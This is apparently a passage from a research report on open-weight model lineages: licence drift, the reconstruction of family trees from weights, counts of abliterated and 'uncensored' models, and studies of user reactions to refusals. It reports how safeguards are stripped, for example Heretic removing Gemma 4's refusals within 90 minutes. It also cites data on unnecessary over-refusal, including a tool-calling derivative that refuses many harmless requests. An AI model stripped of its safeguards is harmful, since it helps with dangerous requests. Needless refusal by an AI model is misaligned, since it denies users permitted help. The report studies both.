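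Relatives of every kind were far more alike than random pairs. Similarity generally fell with the number of generations between two models and with the number of links connecting them. But two siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent) resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. The researchers repeated the analysis with other measures of similarity and with model cards instead of metadata, and found the same general trends.

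A small calculation shows why the result for siblings is surprising. Suppose each trait has two possible values and each derivative changes each trait with probability m, independently of the others. A derivative then matches its parent on a share 1 − m of the traits. Two siblings match on a trait if both kept it or both changed it, which gives

(1 − m)² + m².

Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent if fine-tuners tend to make the same changes. If each trait changes independently with probability m = 0.1, parent and child match on 90 per cent of traits and siblings on only 82 per cent. But if there are ten traits, and fine-tuners change the same two with probability 0.9 and leave the other eight alone, parent and child match on 82 per cent of traits and siblings on 96 per cent.

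Some of the shared direction may come from how models are documented. Siblings share a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks, and fine-tuning software writes standard text into many model cards. The largest families also dominate the sample of sibling pairs, because a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs and a parent with two contributes one.

Other traits changed in a consistent direction too. The task listed for a model changed in 23 per cent of links between parent and derivative. Large parent models tend to be labelled with many languages, while their derivatives are labelled with one or a few, most often English. These labels can differ from a model's behaviour, since a fine-tune labelled as English-only may still write good French.

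Similar labels on sibling models therefore do not show that the models' values changed together. Their values may have done so if people fine-tuned the same model on similar collections of helpful answers.

### How licences lose their conditions

The licence is the label closest to a written statement of a developer's values. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, prohibits some uses, including generating pornography. It also requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative to include the licence agreement. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent and a derivative and found that the licence changed in 14.98 per cent of them, or about 48,000.

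To test whether licences changed in a consistent direction between parent models and their derivatives, researchers ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran down the list. The best ranking fitted 84 per cent of the changes, compared with about half if the changes had been random. The licences of Gemma and several Llama models were near the top, above permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as people keep the notices, and copyleft licences, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. Gemma's licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without Google's restrictions on use. Such changes can breach the parent model's licence.

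If a licence had a 15 per cent chance of changing at each generation, only 44 per cent of fifth-generation models would come from a line in which it had never changed. The chance of a change is probably higher for restrictive licences, because the 15 per cent average includes many parents with permissive licences, which have few conditions to lose.

Google's conditions would become rarer even if all Gemma derivatives were equally popular, because each change occurs between a parent and its own derivative. Population geneticists would call this a change in transmission rather than selection.

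Changing a model's licence doesn't alter its weights, so licence changes don't show whether a developer's other values are lost too. An exact copy of Gemma refuses just as often as the original even if it carries an MIT licence, and somebody can remove a derivative's refusals but keep Google's licence.

The reasons for licence drift are uncertain. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, suggest that the causes are convenience, limited knowledge of licences and perhaps platforms' default settings. Neither group asked the people who changed the licences why they did so. If defaults and ignorance explain most of the changes, developers' conditions are disappearing mainly through neglect, much as fine-tuning can weaken refusals without anyone intending it.

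Derivatives also come with less documentation. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its derivative's, a difference of about 5,000 characters, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates they were generated automatically. Developers use model cards to describe a model's risks and intended uses, so someone who downloads a derivative may never see the parent's warnings.

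### From models to applications

Licence terms also appear to get lost when programmers build models into software. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. In the chains with a known licence at every step, permissive licences survived to the end 95.1 per cent of the time, while every category with stronger obligations survived less than 7 per cent of the time. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence restricts its uses, 314 dropped those restrictions.

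Programmers may not be inheriting permissive licences carefully, even though 95 per cent of these licences survive from the start of a chain to the end. In the 2025 study, 91.1 per cent of all application licences were permissive, so most permissive chains would appear to preserve their licences even if programmers ignored the earlier ones completely.

An application's licence also usually covers its own code, so an MIT label on the application doesn't necessarily mean that the programmer has relicensed the model. The number of violations depends heavily on which obligations researchers count. The 2025 study counted 35.5 per cent of links from models to applications as violations under rules that cover the special terms in AI licences, but only 3.2 per cent under the European Union's compatibility rules, which largely omit those terms.

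Even when a model's licence label is unchanged, the licence text and copyright notice may be missing. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8 per cent of models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice, so most gave no credit to the model's developer.

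### Reconstructing family trees from the weights

All the studies of parents and derivatives described so far rely on uploaders to name the parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that uploaders do this for fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face. Derivatives with no named parent may not be typical, since uploaders who break a parent's licence have a reason not to name it.

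Researchers can recover many of these links from the models' weights. Fine-tunes of one parent have similar weights, which makes them easy to merge and also makes the distance between two models' weights a good clue to whether they are related. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used properties of the weights to reconstruct a graph of more than 500 models without relying on their documentation.

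Because distance alone does not identify which model is the parent, Horwitz and colleagues added rules based on how people use the hub. The parent was uploaded before its derivative in 99.73 per cent of more than 400,000 documented links, so their method assumes this order. It also assumes that quantized models have no descendants, because 99.41 per cent of them had none. Other rules separate successive saved copies of one training run, which should form a chain, from versions trained from one parent with different settings, which should form a fan. To save computing time, the method compares only 100 of each model's units.

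| Family | Links recovered by the 2024 method | Links recovered by Horwitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 33% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (images) | 51% | 85% |

About one link in five is still wrong in the two language families. The researchers could check their results only against documented links, and undocumented ones may be harder to recover. When a merge's documentation listed its parents, the method used that list instead of inferring them from the weights.

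Some uploaders may actively disguise a model's origin, or falsely claim to have made the parent of somebody else's successful model. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, developed a test for such cases. They write θ_P for the parent's weights, θ_C for the supposed child's and θ₀ for the weights from which the parent's own training began, and construct a third model with the weights

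θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

This third model is meant to represent the knowledge that the child lost or changed. The test gives all three models the same inputs and checks whether the parent's knowledge equals what the child kept plus what the third model holds. The researchers describe this match as a necessary condition of descent, so a clear mismatch counts against a claimed relationship, but a match alone does not prove it.

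Reconstructed family trees show a model's ancestry more reliably than its values. Abliteration makes only a small change to the weights, so an abliterated model stays close to its parent in the tree even if it never refuses a request. Researchers who use these trees to find uncensored models still need other evidence, such as a model's name or its answers.

### Short lineages and rare merges

Most lineages are short, which limits how much change can accumulate. Horwitz and colleagues found that 55 per cent of language models were one link from the original model in their tree, and just over 5 per cent were at least five links away. A few families are much deeper, and Laufer and colleagues found some with nearly 40 generations.

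Merges are much rarer than other derivatives, and missing records probably do not explain the difference. Many merges are made with a few popular software packages that usually record the parents automatically, so merges may be better documented than other derivatives. Recombination in the strict sense therefore plays only a small part in how traits currently pass between models, and almost all change happens along single lines of descent.

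A few merges could still have a large effect if people build on them. Horwitz and colleagues report that merged language models have about 30 per cent more influence than unmerged siblings, measured by the downloads of their descendants. They warn that merging may not be the cause, because the choice of good parents could explain some of the difference. Merging is also about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models.

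### Whether behaviour is inherited

Horwitz and colleagues provide some evidence that related models resemble each other in behaviour as well as in labels. The family descended from Mistral 7B contains about 17,500 models, but only 300 had known scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular falsehoods. The researchers estimated a model's score by averaging those of its five nearest relatives in the graph. Their estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline that ignored ancestry.

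TruthfulQA partly measures ability, so this result does not isolate a value. An average error of 3.1 points can also hide the changes that matter most here. The Swiss court's Llama lost 7.1 points on the same test after abliteration, and an estimate based on unedited relatives would have missed most of that loss.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested safety behaviour in public derivatives of two small assistants, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion). They used 15 public question sets and had three AI models judge the answers by majority vote. The table shows how far each derivative scored above or below its family's original assistant, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean less safe behaviour in the first two columns, more refusals of harmless requests in the third, and weaker knowledge and reasoning in the fourth.

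| Derivative | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2** | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
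| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| **Qwen3** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Safety rose in some derivatives and fell in others, even when they came from the same assistant. Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points on harmful requests for the Llama family, but they include the pretrained Llama, which is the model the assistant was built from. Without it, the average loss for the seven derivatives is 3.1 points. Much of that loss comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose scores are all close to the pretrained model's. Its maker may have started from the pretrained model, in which case it never received most of the assistant's safety training.

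The abliterated Llama lost 1.9 points on harmful requests, a much smaller drop than abliteration usually causes. The edit may have been weak, or the small original may already have complied with many of the requests.

The safest derivative, Qwen3-FC, is a version for calling software tools. It gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on harmless ones, which is consistent with it having become more likely to refuse any request.

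In these models, fine-tuning reduced general ability more consistently than it reduced safety. All eleven derivatives scored lower on knowledge and reasoning, by about 9 points on average in each family. The tests did not measure the special skills the derivatives were made for, so the models may have improved at their intended jobs. The researchers chose well-documented models with a mix of purposes, including some made deliberately unsafe, so the averages do not describe Hugging Face as a whole.

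Han and Takahashi also compared the refusal direction in each derivative with the one in its original assistant. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in the Llama family and from 0.71 to 0.98 in the Qwen family. The similarity was only weakly related to how much the derivative's overall scores had fallen. Sushi-Coder became much less safe although its refusal direction was almost the same as its parent's, so a derivative can inherit the internal pattern for refusal but use it less often.

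Controlled experiments show a more regular loss of safety behaviour. *SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families on four ordinary tasks and often found that attacks succeeded more easily afterwards. It tested only one round of fine-tuning, and Han and Takahashi likewise compared each derivative with the original assistant instead of tracking changes across successive generations. How quickly safety behaviour fades over many generations is therefore still unknown.

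## How many uncensored models there are and how much they are used

Removing a model's refusals costs little money, so how common uncensored models become depends mostly on how many people make them and how many others download them. Nobody keeps an official count, and published figures differ widely because they are based on different definitions of an uncensored model.

Two studies from 2025 used broad definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified language models on Hugging Face by their documentation and ancestry, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched the hub for keywords. The figures from 2026 are narrower. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May, counts only abliterated models. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) covers three labels. In The Irish Times'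 *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a syndicated Financial Times article, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann gives a figure for Heretic, his program that automates abliteration.

| Source | Date of count | What it counts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Language models that appear to lack safeguards, for whatever reason | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Language models that match any of 18 keywords | 8,608 |
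| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic, according to its maker | over 3,500 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models labelled abliterated, uncensored or heretic | over 6,500 |

The later totals are smaller because they use narrower definitions, so they aren't evidence of a decline. NPR found about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in 2026, though some growth was to be expected because the technique dates from 2024. Lin and colleagues also found an increase under their own definition, from 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

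Stokel-Walker's total is only about 500 higher than NPR's, even though it covers two more labels and comes two months later. The reporters may have searched differently, since searching for a tag returns different results from searching for a word in a model's name. A difference of a few hundred between such counts is therefore weak evidence of growth.

Uncensored versions of new models now appear very soon after release. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and the newspaper's reporters used Heretic on Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. People could therefore choose a version of Gemma 4 without its refusals almost from the start, although such a version may still attract few users.

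### What a keyword search finds

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched model names, tags and model cards for terms such as "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unlock" and "roleplay", then excluded image generators and other models that do not write text. As of 9 September 2025, this left 8,608 repositories (a model's page and files on the hub) from 1,303 accounts. They had 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 repositories without download figures.

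The keyword search may count a role-play model that refuses as often as its parent, and it misses uncensored models with unusual names. The 20 modified models that complied with most unsafe requests in the study's tests were not a random sample, because the selection favoured large and recent models and required signs of deliberate modification. The tests show that models made to be uncensored usually are, but they do not establish how many of the 8,608 models were made to be uncensored.

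Among the five unmodified models in the tests, DeepSeek's reasoning version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 39 per cent of the requests, compared with an average of about 14 per cent for the other four. Modification raised compliance least for requests to produce biased material, such as a rejection letter that hints at the applicant's race. The study suggests that makers of uncensored models care less about removing these refusals than other refusals.

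Models from a few accounts get most of the downloads. The five most downloaded accounts have 60.6 per cent of the total, the top ten 76.8 per cent and the top twenty 85.8 per cent. Repositories from accounts outside the top twenty average about 1,500 downloads each. The study's abstract attributes the 60.6 per cent to the top 5 per cent of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, which cannot have fewer downloads than the top twenty.

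The most active account, mradermacher, hosts 1,593 repositories and has 21.5 per cent of all downloads. The study describes it and several other large accounts as systematically converting and hosting models. They repackage models, often made by other people, to run on ordinary computers, so the accounts with the most downloads did not necessarily remove the refusals themselves. A few people who choose what to convert can therefore have a large influence on which uncensored models spread.

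### The shift from Llama to Qwen

Llama models are the most common parents in the keyword search, with 4,386 modified versions, or about half of the total. More recent versions have a wider range of parents. The table shows each family's share of the modified models before and after 1 March 2025.

| Family | Developer | Before March 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 16.6% | 32.1% |
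| Gemma | Google | 4.2% | 11.9% |
| Phi | Microsoft | 3.5% | 1.4% |

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* suggests that Phi declined because its safeguards are harder to remove. Phi may also have become less popular overall. The study did not rule this out, because it did not compare how often people modified each family for other purposes. The paper links Qwen's rise to the growing worldwide use of Chinese models, its multilingual ability and its good documentation for fine-tuning. Alibaba also released the Qwen3 generation shortly after the dividing date, which gave people more models to modify.

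The shift affects more than refusals because uncensored models can keep their parents' other values. The abliterated Qwen that Ko tested answered questions about the Tiananmen crackdown but still repeated much of Beijing's position on Taiwan. If other Qwen derivatives behave the same way, people who choose an uncensored model to escape restrictions are increasingly likely to get one that repeats such positions. None of the study's explanations for Qwen's popularity involve its political positions, so those positions seem to be spreading as a side effect. The evidence is indirect, since the percentages measure uploads rather than downloads and Ko tested only one Qwen model.

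### Counting uncensored models by their ancestry

Lin and colleagues wanted to find models that keyword searches miss. ToxicHermes's maker, for example, does not describe the model as uncensored, but says on its page that it was trained on a dataset of harmful content. When the researchers tested the model, it answered 93 per cent of harmful requests.

Researchers collected 17,104 language models through searches and directories and built a graph linking each one to its parents and training data. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, along with 171 datasets, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The network combines a model's description with those of its neighbours in the graph and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It can therefore correctly label a model that has a vague description but an uncensored parent.

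The network correctly classified 98.9 per cent of the labelled models held back from training, compared with 74.2 per cent for a simple keyword match. But people had assigned those labels by reading the models' descriptions, so the network's accuracy shows only that its classifications match how the models are described. A separate test of behaviour supports the classification. The researchers put 55 harmful requests to 84 models from the uncensored group and 22 from the censored group. The uncensored models answered 69.3 per cent without a recognisable refusal, and the censored models 23.1 per cent.

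They also worked out how people had made nearly all of the 11,598 models, and compared a sample of each kind with its parents.

| How people made the model | Number | Harmful requests answered by the parents | Harmful requests answered by the new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 744 | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 71.9% | 68.1% |

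About three-quarters of the models are compressed copies of others that were already uncensored. Merging added few new cases of removal, since the parents in the sample already answered most of the requests. That leaves about 2,200 models made by training, fine-tuning or abliteration. The total of 11,598 is therefore far higher than the number of times people have separated refusals from capability. Compression hardly affected how often the models complied, so derivatives reliably inherit the change once somebody has made it.

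The balance between methods seems to have changed since then. In mid-2025, this list had about three times as many trained or fine-tuned models as abliterated ones. By May 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those uncensored by other methods, according to research cited by NPR from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. The two sources may have counted compressed copies differently. But if the change is real, a typical uncensored model may now be closer to its developer's values than one from 2023, since abliteration tends to change those values less than fine-tuning does.

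### Models that never had safeguards

Lin and colleagues count a model as uncensored if it lacks adequate filtering and ethical safeguards, whatever the reason. Their list therefore includes pretrained models that were never trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unaltered pretrained model from the French company Mistral.

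Four more of the top ten are pretrained models from the research group EleutherAI, with 30 million downloads between them, and two are assistants that Mistral itself published, with 22.6 million. The researchers report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. These seven models account for about 73 million, or 40 per cent, of that total.

Counting pretrained models that never had safeguards may make sense for someone worried about misuse, because they too can help with harmful requests. It doesn't make sense for judging whether capability has separated from a developer's values, because people who download a pretrained Mistral model get what Mistral chose to release. The uncensored model reported in headlines as having 19 million downloads is therefore quite different from an abliterated Llama, whose safeguards were removed after Meta released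 it.

### Uncensored models as a share of the whole

Hugging Face had over two million models in September 2025, so the 8,608 repositories in the keyword search were about 0.4 per cent of the total. Lin and colleagues' broader count raises the share to about 0.6 per cent. Many of the models on the site transcribe speech, generate images or sort text into categories, and have no refusals to remove, so the share among models that developers trained to refuse must be higher, by an unknown amount.

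The uncensored models in the keyword search had 43.1 million downloads altogether, while a single ordinary assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the hub's download history, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Downloads of the models in the keyword search equal about 2 per cent of that total, and downloads of those on Lin and colleagues' list equal about 8 per cent, or 5 per cent without the seven unaltered models. These percentages are rough because each team gathered its download figures separately.

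Repositories in the keyword search averaged about 5,500 downloads, roughly twice the average in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. This does not show that people prefer models without refusals, because language models may attract more downloads than other kinds of model, and a few very popular uploads raise both averages. Downloads were uneven in Hugging Face listings from June 2026. One uncensored derivative of Qwen3.6 had 628,000 downloads, while others on the same page had between 823 and about 23,000. In another listing that month, one uncensored Gemma 4 had 437,000 and a different one had about 5,000.

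By either measure, most of what people downloaded from the hub up to 2025 was not uncensored, even though refusals were easy to remove.

### Why downloads are not users

Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. Someone who runs models on rented computers may download the same file each time a new machine starts, so a user who starts ten machines a day could add 3,650 downloads in a year. Weidmann's figure of 13 million downloads for over 3,500 Heretic models averages about 3,700 each, so one such user could account for nearly all of an average model's downloads.

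Weidmann's figure also comes from someone with an interest in the tool's success. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) likewise refers to thousands of abliterated models with millions of downloads, but Orr co-founded Alice, a company that sells AI security services and also gains from a large number. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if one of them had a reason to play the numbers down. Orr's post also reports that 17,800 GitHub accounts had starred Heretic by April 2026. A star is a public bookmark that each account can give only once, so stars come closer than downloads to a count of people, though they show interest and not use.

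Downloads can also understate use, because a company can in principle serve all its customers from one downloaded copy. Lin and colleagues found that Muah.AI, a paid role-play service with over 14,000 active users, ran on two uncensored models that it had renamed. They also found 3,826 of the models in their study, a third of the total, on five other hubs, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Hugging Face's figures do not include downloads from those sites.

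*Uncensored AI in the Wild* probably also undercounts downloads of compressed models, because it treats a model as uncompressed when its metadata does not mention compression. It reports that compressed models make up 47.5 per cent of the repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads, and concludes that people mostly want full-quality versions. This is hard to reconcile with its other results, which attribute 2.76 million downloads to all models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, but 9.2 million to the account mradermacher alone. All seven of mradermacher's models in the test sample use GGUF.

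### Hosted uncensored models

People can also use an uncensored model without downloading it, through a company that runs it for them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 available on 3 October 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. The paper takes this as a sign that such models run mostly on people's own machines or private servers. This is weak evidence, because OpenRouter would have had only about two uncensored models even if they were as common there as on Hugging Face. The number of models on offer also doesn't measure how much people use them.

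Lin and colleagues used directories of AI applications to look for more specialised services, and identified 52 websites that together ran on 98 of the models on their list. Most of these sites also offered censored or closed models. The true number of websites is probably higher, because the researchers could confirm which models a site used for only about a third of their candidates. On GitHub they found another 229 applications built on uncensored models, and judged only 14 to have a malicious purpose. Of 16,106 listings on three underground forums, 32 concerned uncensored models.

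Companies began to sell this kind of access more openly in 2026. In July, Featherless was advertising uncensored derivatives of Qwen and Gemma that customers could use at a flat rate without downloading anything. In September, Abliteration.ai began to offer altered models, including a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which cites a TechCrunch story. By late October, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* was sending customers' requests to whichever of several providers had an abliterated GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek model available.

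Hosting gives people access to uncensored models that are too large for their own computers. The most common size in the keyword search was about 8 billion parameters, which a good home graphics card can run. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a flagship model, wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after Anthropic's researchers removed its safety restrictions. The number of people who use hosted versions of such models is unknown.

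A company that hosts a model also has some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Abliteration.ai offers customers a moderation layer that lets them set their own limits, but according to SC Media it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. The host or its customers can therefore add new restrictions to a model that has lost its developer's refusals, and these may differ from the developer's.

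## Whether users choose models for their lack of refusals

Download counts show how far uncensored models have spread, but not why people choose them. Someone may download an abliterated Qwen because it never refuses, because it runs well on a laptop or because it came up first in a search. Only the first reason amounts to selection on values, in which models spread more or less because of their values.

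### Comparing a model with its uncensored copy

The cleanest test would use two models with equal capability and different values. A service could randomly give half its users the original model and the other half an abliterated copy, at the same price and under the same name, then count how many in each group came back. In *RAW*, a study of how people react to refusals, Kireyev (2026) describes two obstacles to such trials: the service would have to comply deliberately with risky requests, and a company that rents access to somebody else's model cannot change what that model refuses.

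An uncensored derivative and its parent come close to the required pair because abliteration usually reduces capability only slightly. However, Fafuła found that abliteration also changes decisions that involve no refusal. The way people obtain the two models causes larger problems.

Hubs count downloads of each compressed copy of a model separately. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 17,727 candidate pages on Hugging Face and found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of more than two per original. The original's page may therefore leave out most of a model's downloads. The parent model has compressed copies too, so a fair comparison of downloads has to match the two models by size and format.

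The two models also get different publicity. The parent has a launch announcement and often appears in tutorials and software defaults, while people hear about its uncensored copy through forums and occasional press coverage. Automated systems that download the same model repeatedly raise both download counts, probably the parent's more if more businesses use it. On Lin and colleagues' list, the average uncensored model had thousands of downloads but only seven likes, which are limited to one per user.

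Finally, many people use the parent model through a hosted service and never download it, so download counts miss their use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic on one such service, OpenRouter, where Qwen models processed 5.59 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025. OpenRouter offered almost no uncensored models at the time.

Public download figures for Qwen3 are hard to compare. In June 2026, huihui-ai's abliterated Qwen3 had 188,600 downloads on Ollama, a library of models that people run on their own computers, but that total covered 74 versions since the page opened. The Hugging Face page for another maker's version, *Qwen3-14B-abliterated*, showed 2,587 downloads for one model size over one month. Even comparing downloads of the original and abliterated Qwen3 on Ollama would not isolate the effect of the models' values, because Ollama lists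 the original under its plain name and the abliterated version under its maker's username.

huihui-ai's version of the next generation, Qwen3.5, had already reached 135,700 downloads on Ollama by May 2026. People clearly still wanted abliterated models, but demand for Qwen itself may have grown just as fast.

A fairer test would compare an abliterated model with other fine-tunes of the same parent, which also lack the developer's publicity. Hugging Face lists 229 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, but their capabilities differ, so the comparison would need many of them. Existing download figures cannot show whether users prefer models without refusals, so the small share of downloads that go to uncensored models is not evidence that users like refusals.

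### How users rate refusals

More direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, about 88 per cent accurate, that labelled the rest. The labels distinguished ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer; technical refusals, such as declining to give today's gold price for lack of access to it; and disclaimers, in which the model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

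| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

An ethical refusal won 4 per cent of the time against a normal answer, and a technical refusal won 13 per cent. Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, what kind of answer the opponent gave, and the length and relevance of both answers. With these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

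The 16-point gap may reflect a dislike of moral objections beyond the annoyance of getting no answer. It may also overstate that dislike, because the two kinds of refusal are given to different requests. If one model says it can't look up the gold price and the other invents a figure, some users will notice and prefer the refusal. Users also seem to mind a moral objection much less when the model helps anyway. Ethical disclaimers lowered the chance of winning by 7 points, compared with 10 for technical disclaimers.

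Many of the refusals seem to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30 per cent of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Even when the tool had flagged the request, refusals won only 11 per cent of contests, compared with 7 per cent when it had not. For requests about illegal activity, they won 15 per cent. Longer refusals won more often, perhaps because they gave reasons or offered alternatives.

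Users dislike refusals even when the refusals aren't about morality. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 exchanges that mixed true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. The questions avoided politics and religion, and the refusals said only that the AI was unable to answer, sometimes adding that it had too little or conflicting information. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

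Explaining refusals made them more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. When the system refused some questions, participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

People may still approve of refusals in principle. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants named requests that chatbots should refuse, including those that would lead a model to promote crime or cause physical harm. But when they rated whether responses were ethically appropriate, the way the chatbot responded explained about 22 per cent of the variation, and the user's intent explained almost none. Asking people which rules they support may therefore be a poor way to predict which model they will choose.

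### Whether users leave after a refusal

Kireyev used records of real conversations with 15 models to study whether refusals drive users away, which a vote between two answers doesn't show. Because a model's output is partly random, the same model may refuse one user's request and fulfil an identical request from another. For example, two people asked Vicuna, an open model, for the same violent gangster speech. It refused one, who stopped there, and wrote the speech for the other, who carried on.

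Kireyev compared many such cases by whether the user sent another message, including only requests with at least a slight moderation risk. His main method uses the content of each request to predict both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user will continue. In principle, the estimate is sound if either prediction is accurate. This adjustment matters because people who send risky requests tend to stop sooner whatever the model does. For an open model called Koala, it reduced the gap in continuation rates between refused and answered requests from 21 percentage points to 3.

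Kireyev studied some models in two sets of conversations, one of general traffic and one with extra risky requests, so those models appear twice in the results. Of the 13 combinations of model and conversation set that gave precise estimates, seven showed a clear loss of users after a refusal and six showed no clear effect. The table shows some of these 13 results.

| Model | Conversations | Change in share of users who continue (points) | Clear effect |
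|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Extra risky requests | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Extra risky requests | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | Extra risky requests | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | General traffic | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Extra risky requests | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | General traffic | −1.0 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Extra risky requests | +8.2 | No |

The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model, so the difference must come partly from the users and what they asked. Refusals hurt the model's results less among people who sent more risky requests, some of whom may have expected refusals and been ready to try again. Users often did try again with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of all follow-ups to its refusals, 41 per cent were blank messages, which made the model produce a new answer. Of the written follow-ups, 78 per cent repeated or escalated the request.

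Sending another message is therefore an imperfect sign of satisfaction, since some people continue because a refusal annoyed them and others stop because they accept it. The study also covers only single conversations, so a user who left after a refusal may have returned the next day. Kireyev couldn't measure the strictest models well either. Llama 2 refused 68 per cent of the risky requests it received, which left too few comparable cases in which it had complied.

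His results still make it likely that refusals themselves cause some people to stop. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden difference between matched requests would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. Both Kireyev's conversations and Pasch's contests come from research websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models are now old. The effect could be quite different in size among ordinary users of current models.

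### Role-play and fiction

Role-players are the clearest case of a large group of users whose requests often conflict with developers' rules. Role-play includes interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, and some of it is sexual or violent. Aubakirova and colleagues found that it made up about 52 per cent of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter in 2025. Programming came second, with 15 to 20 per cent.

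Closed models lost much of this use during the year.

| Share of role-play tokens | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight models from outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Chinese open-weight models | 8% | about 15% |

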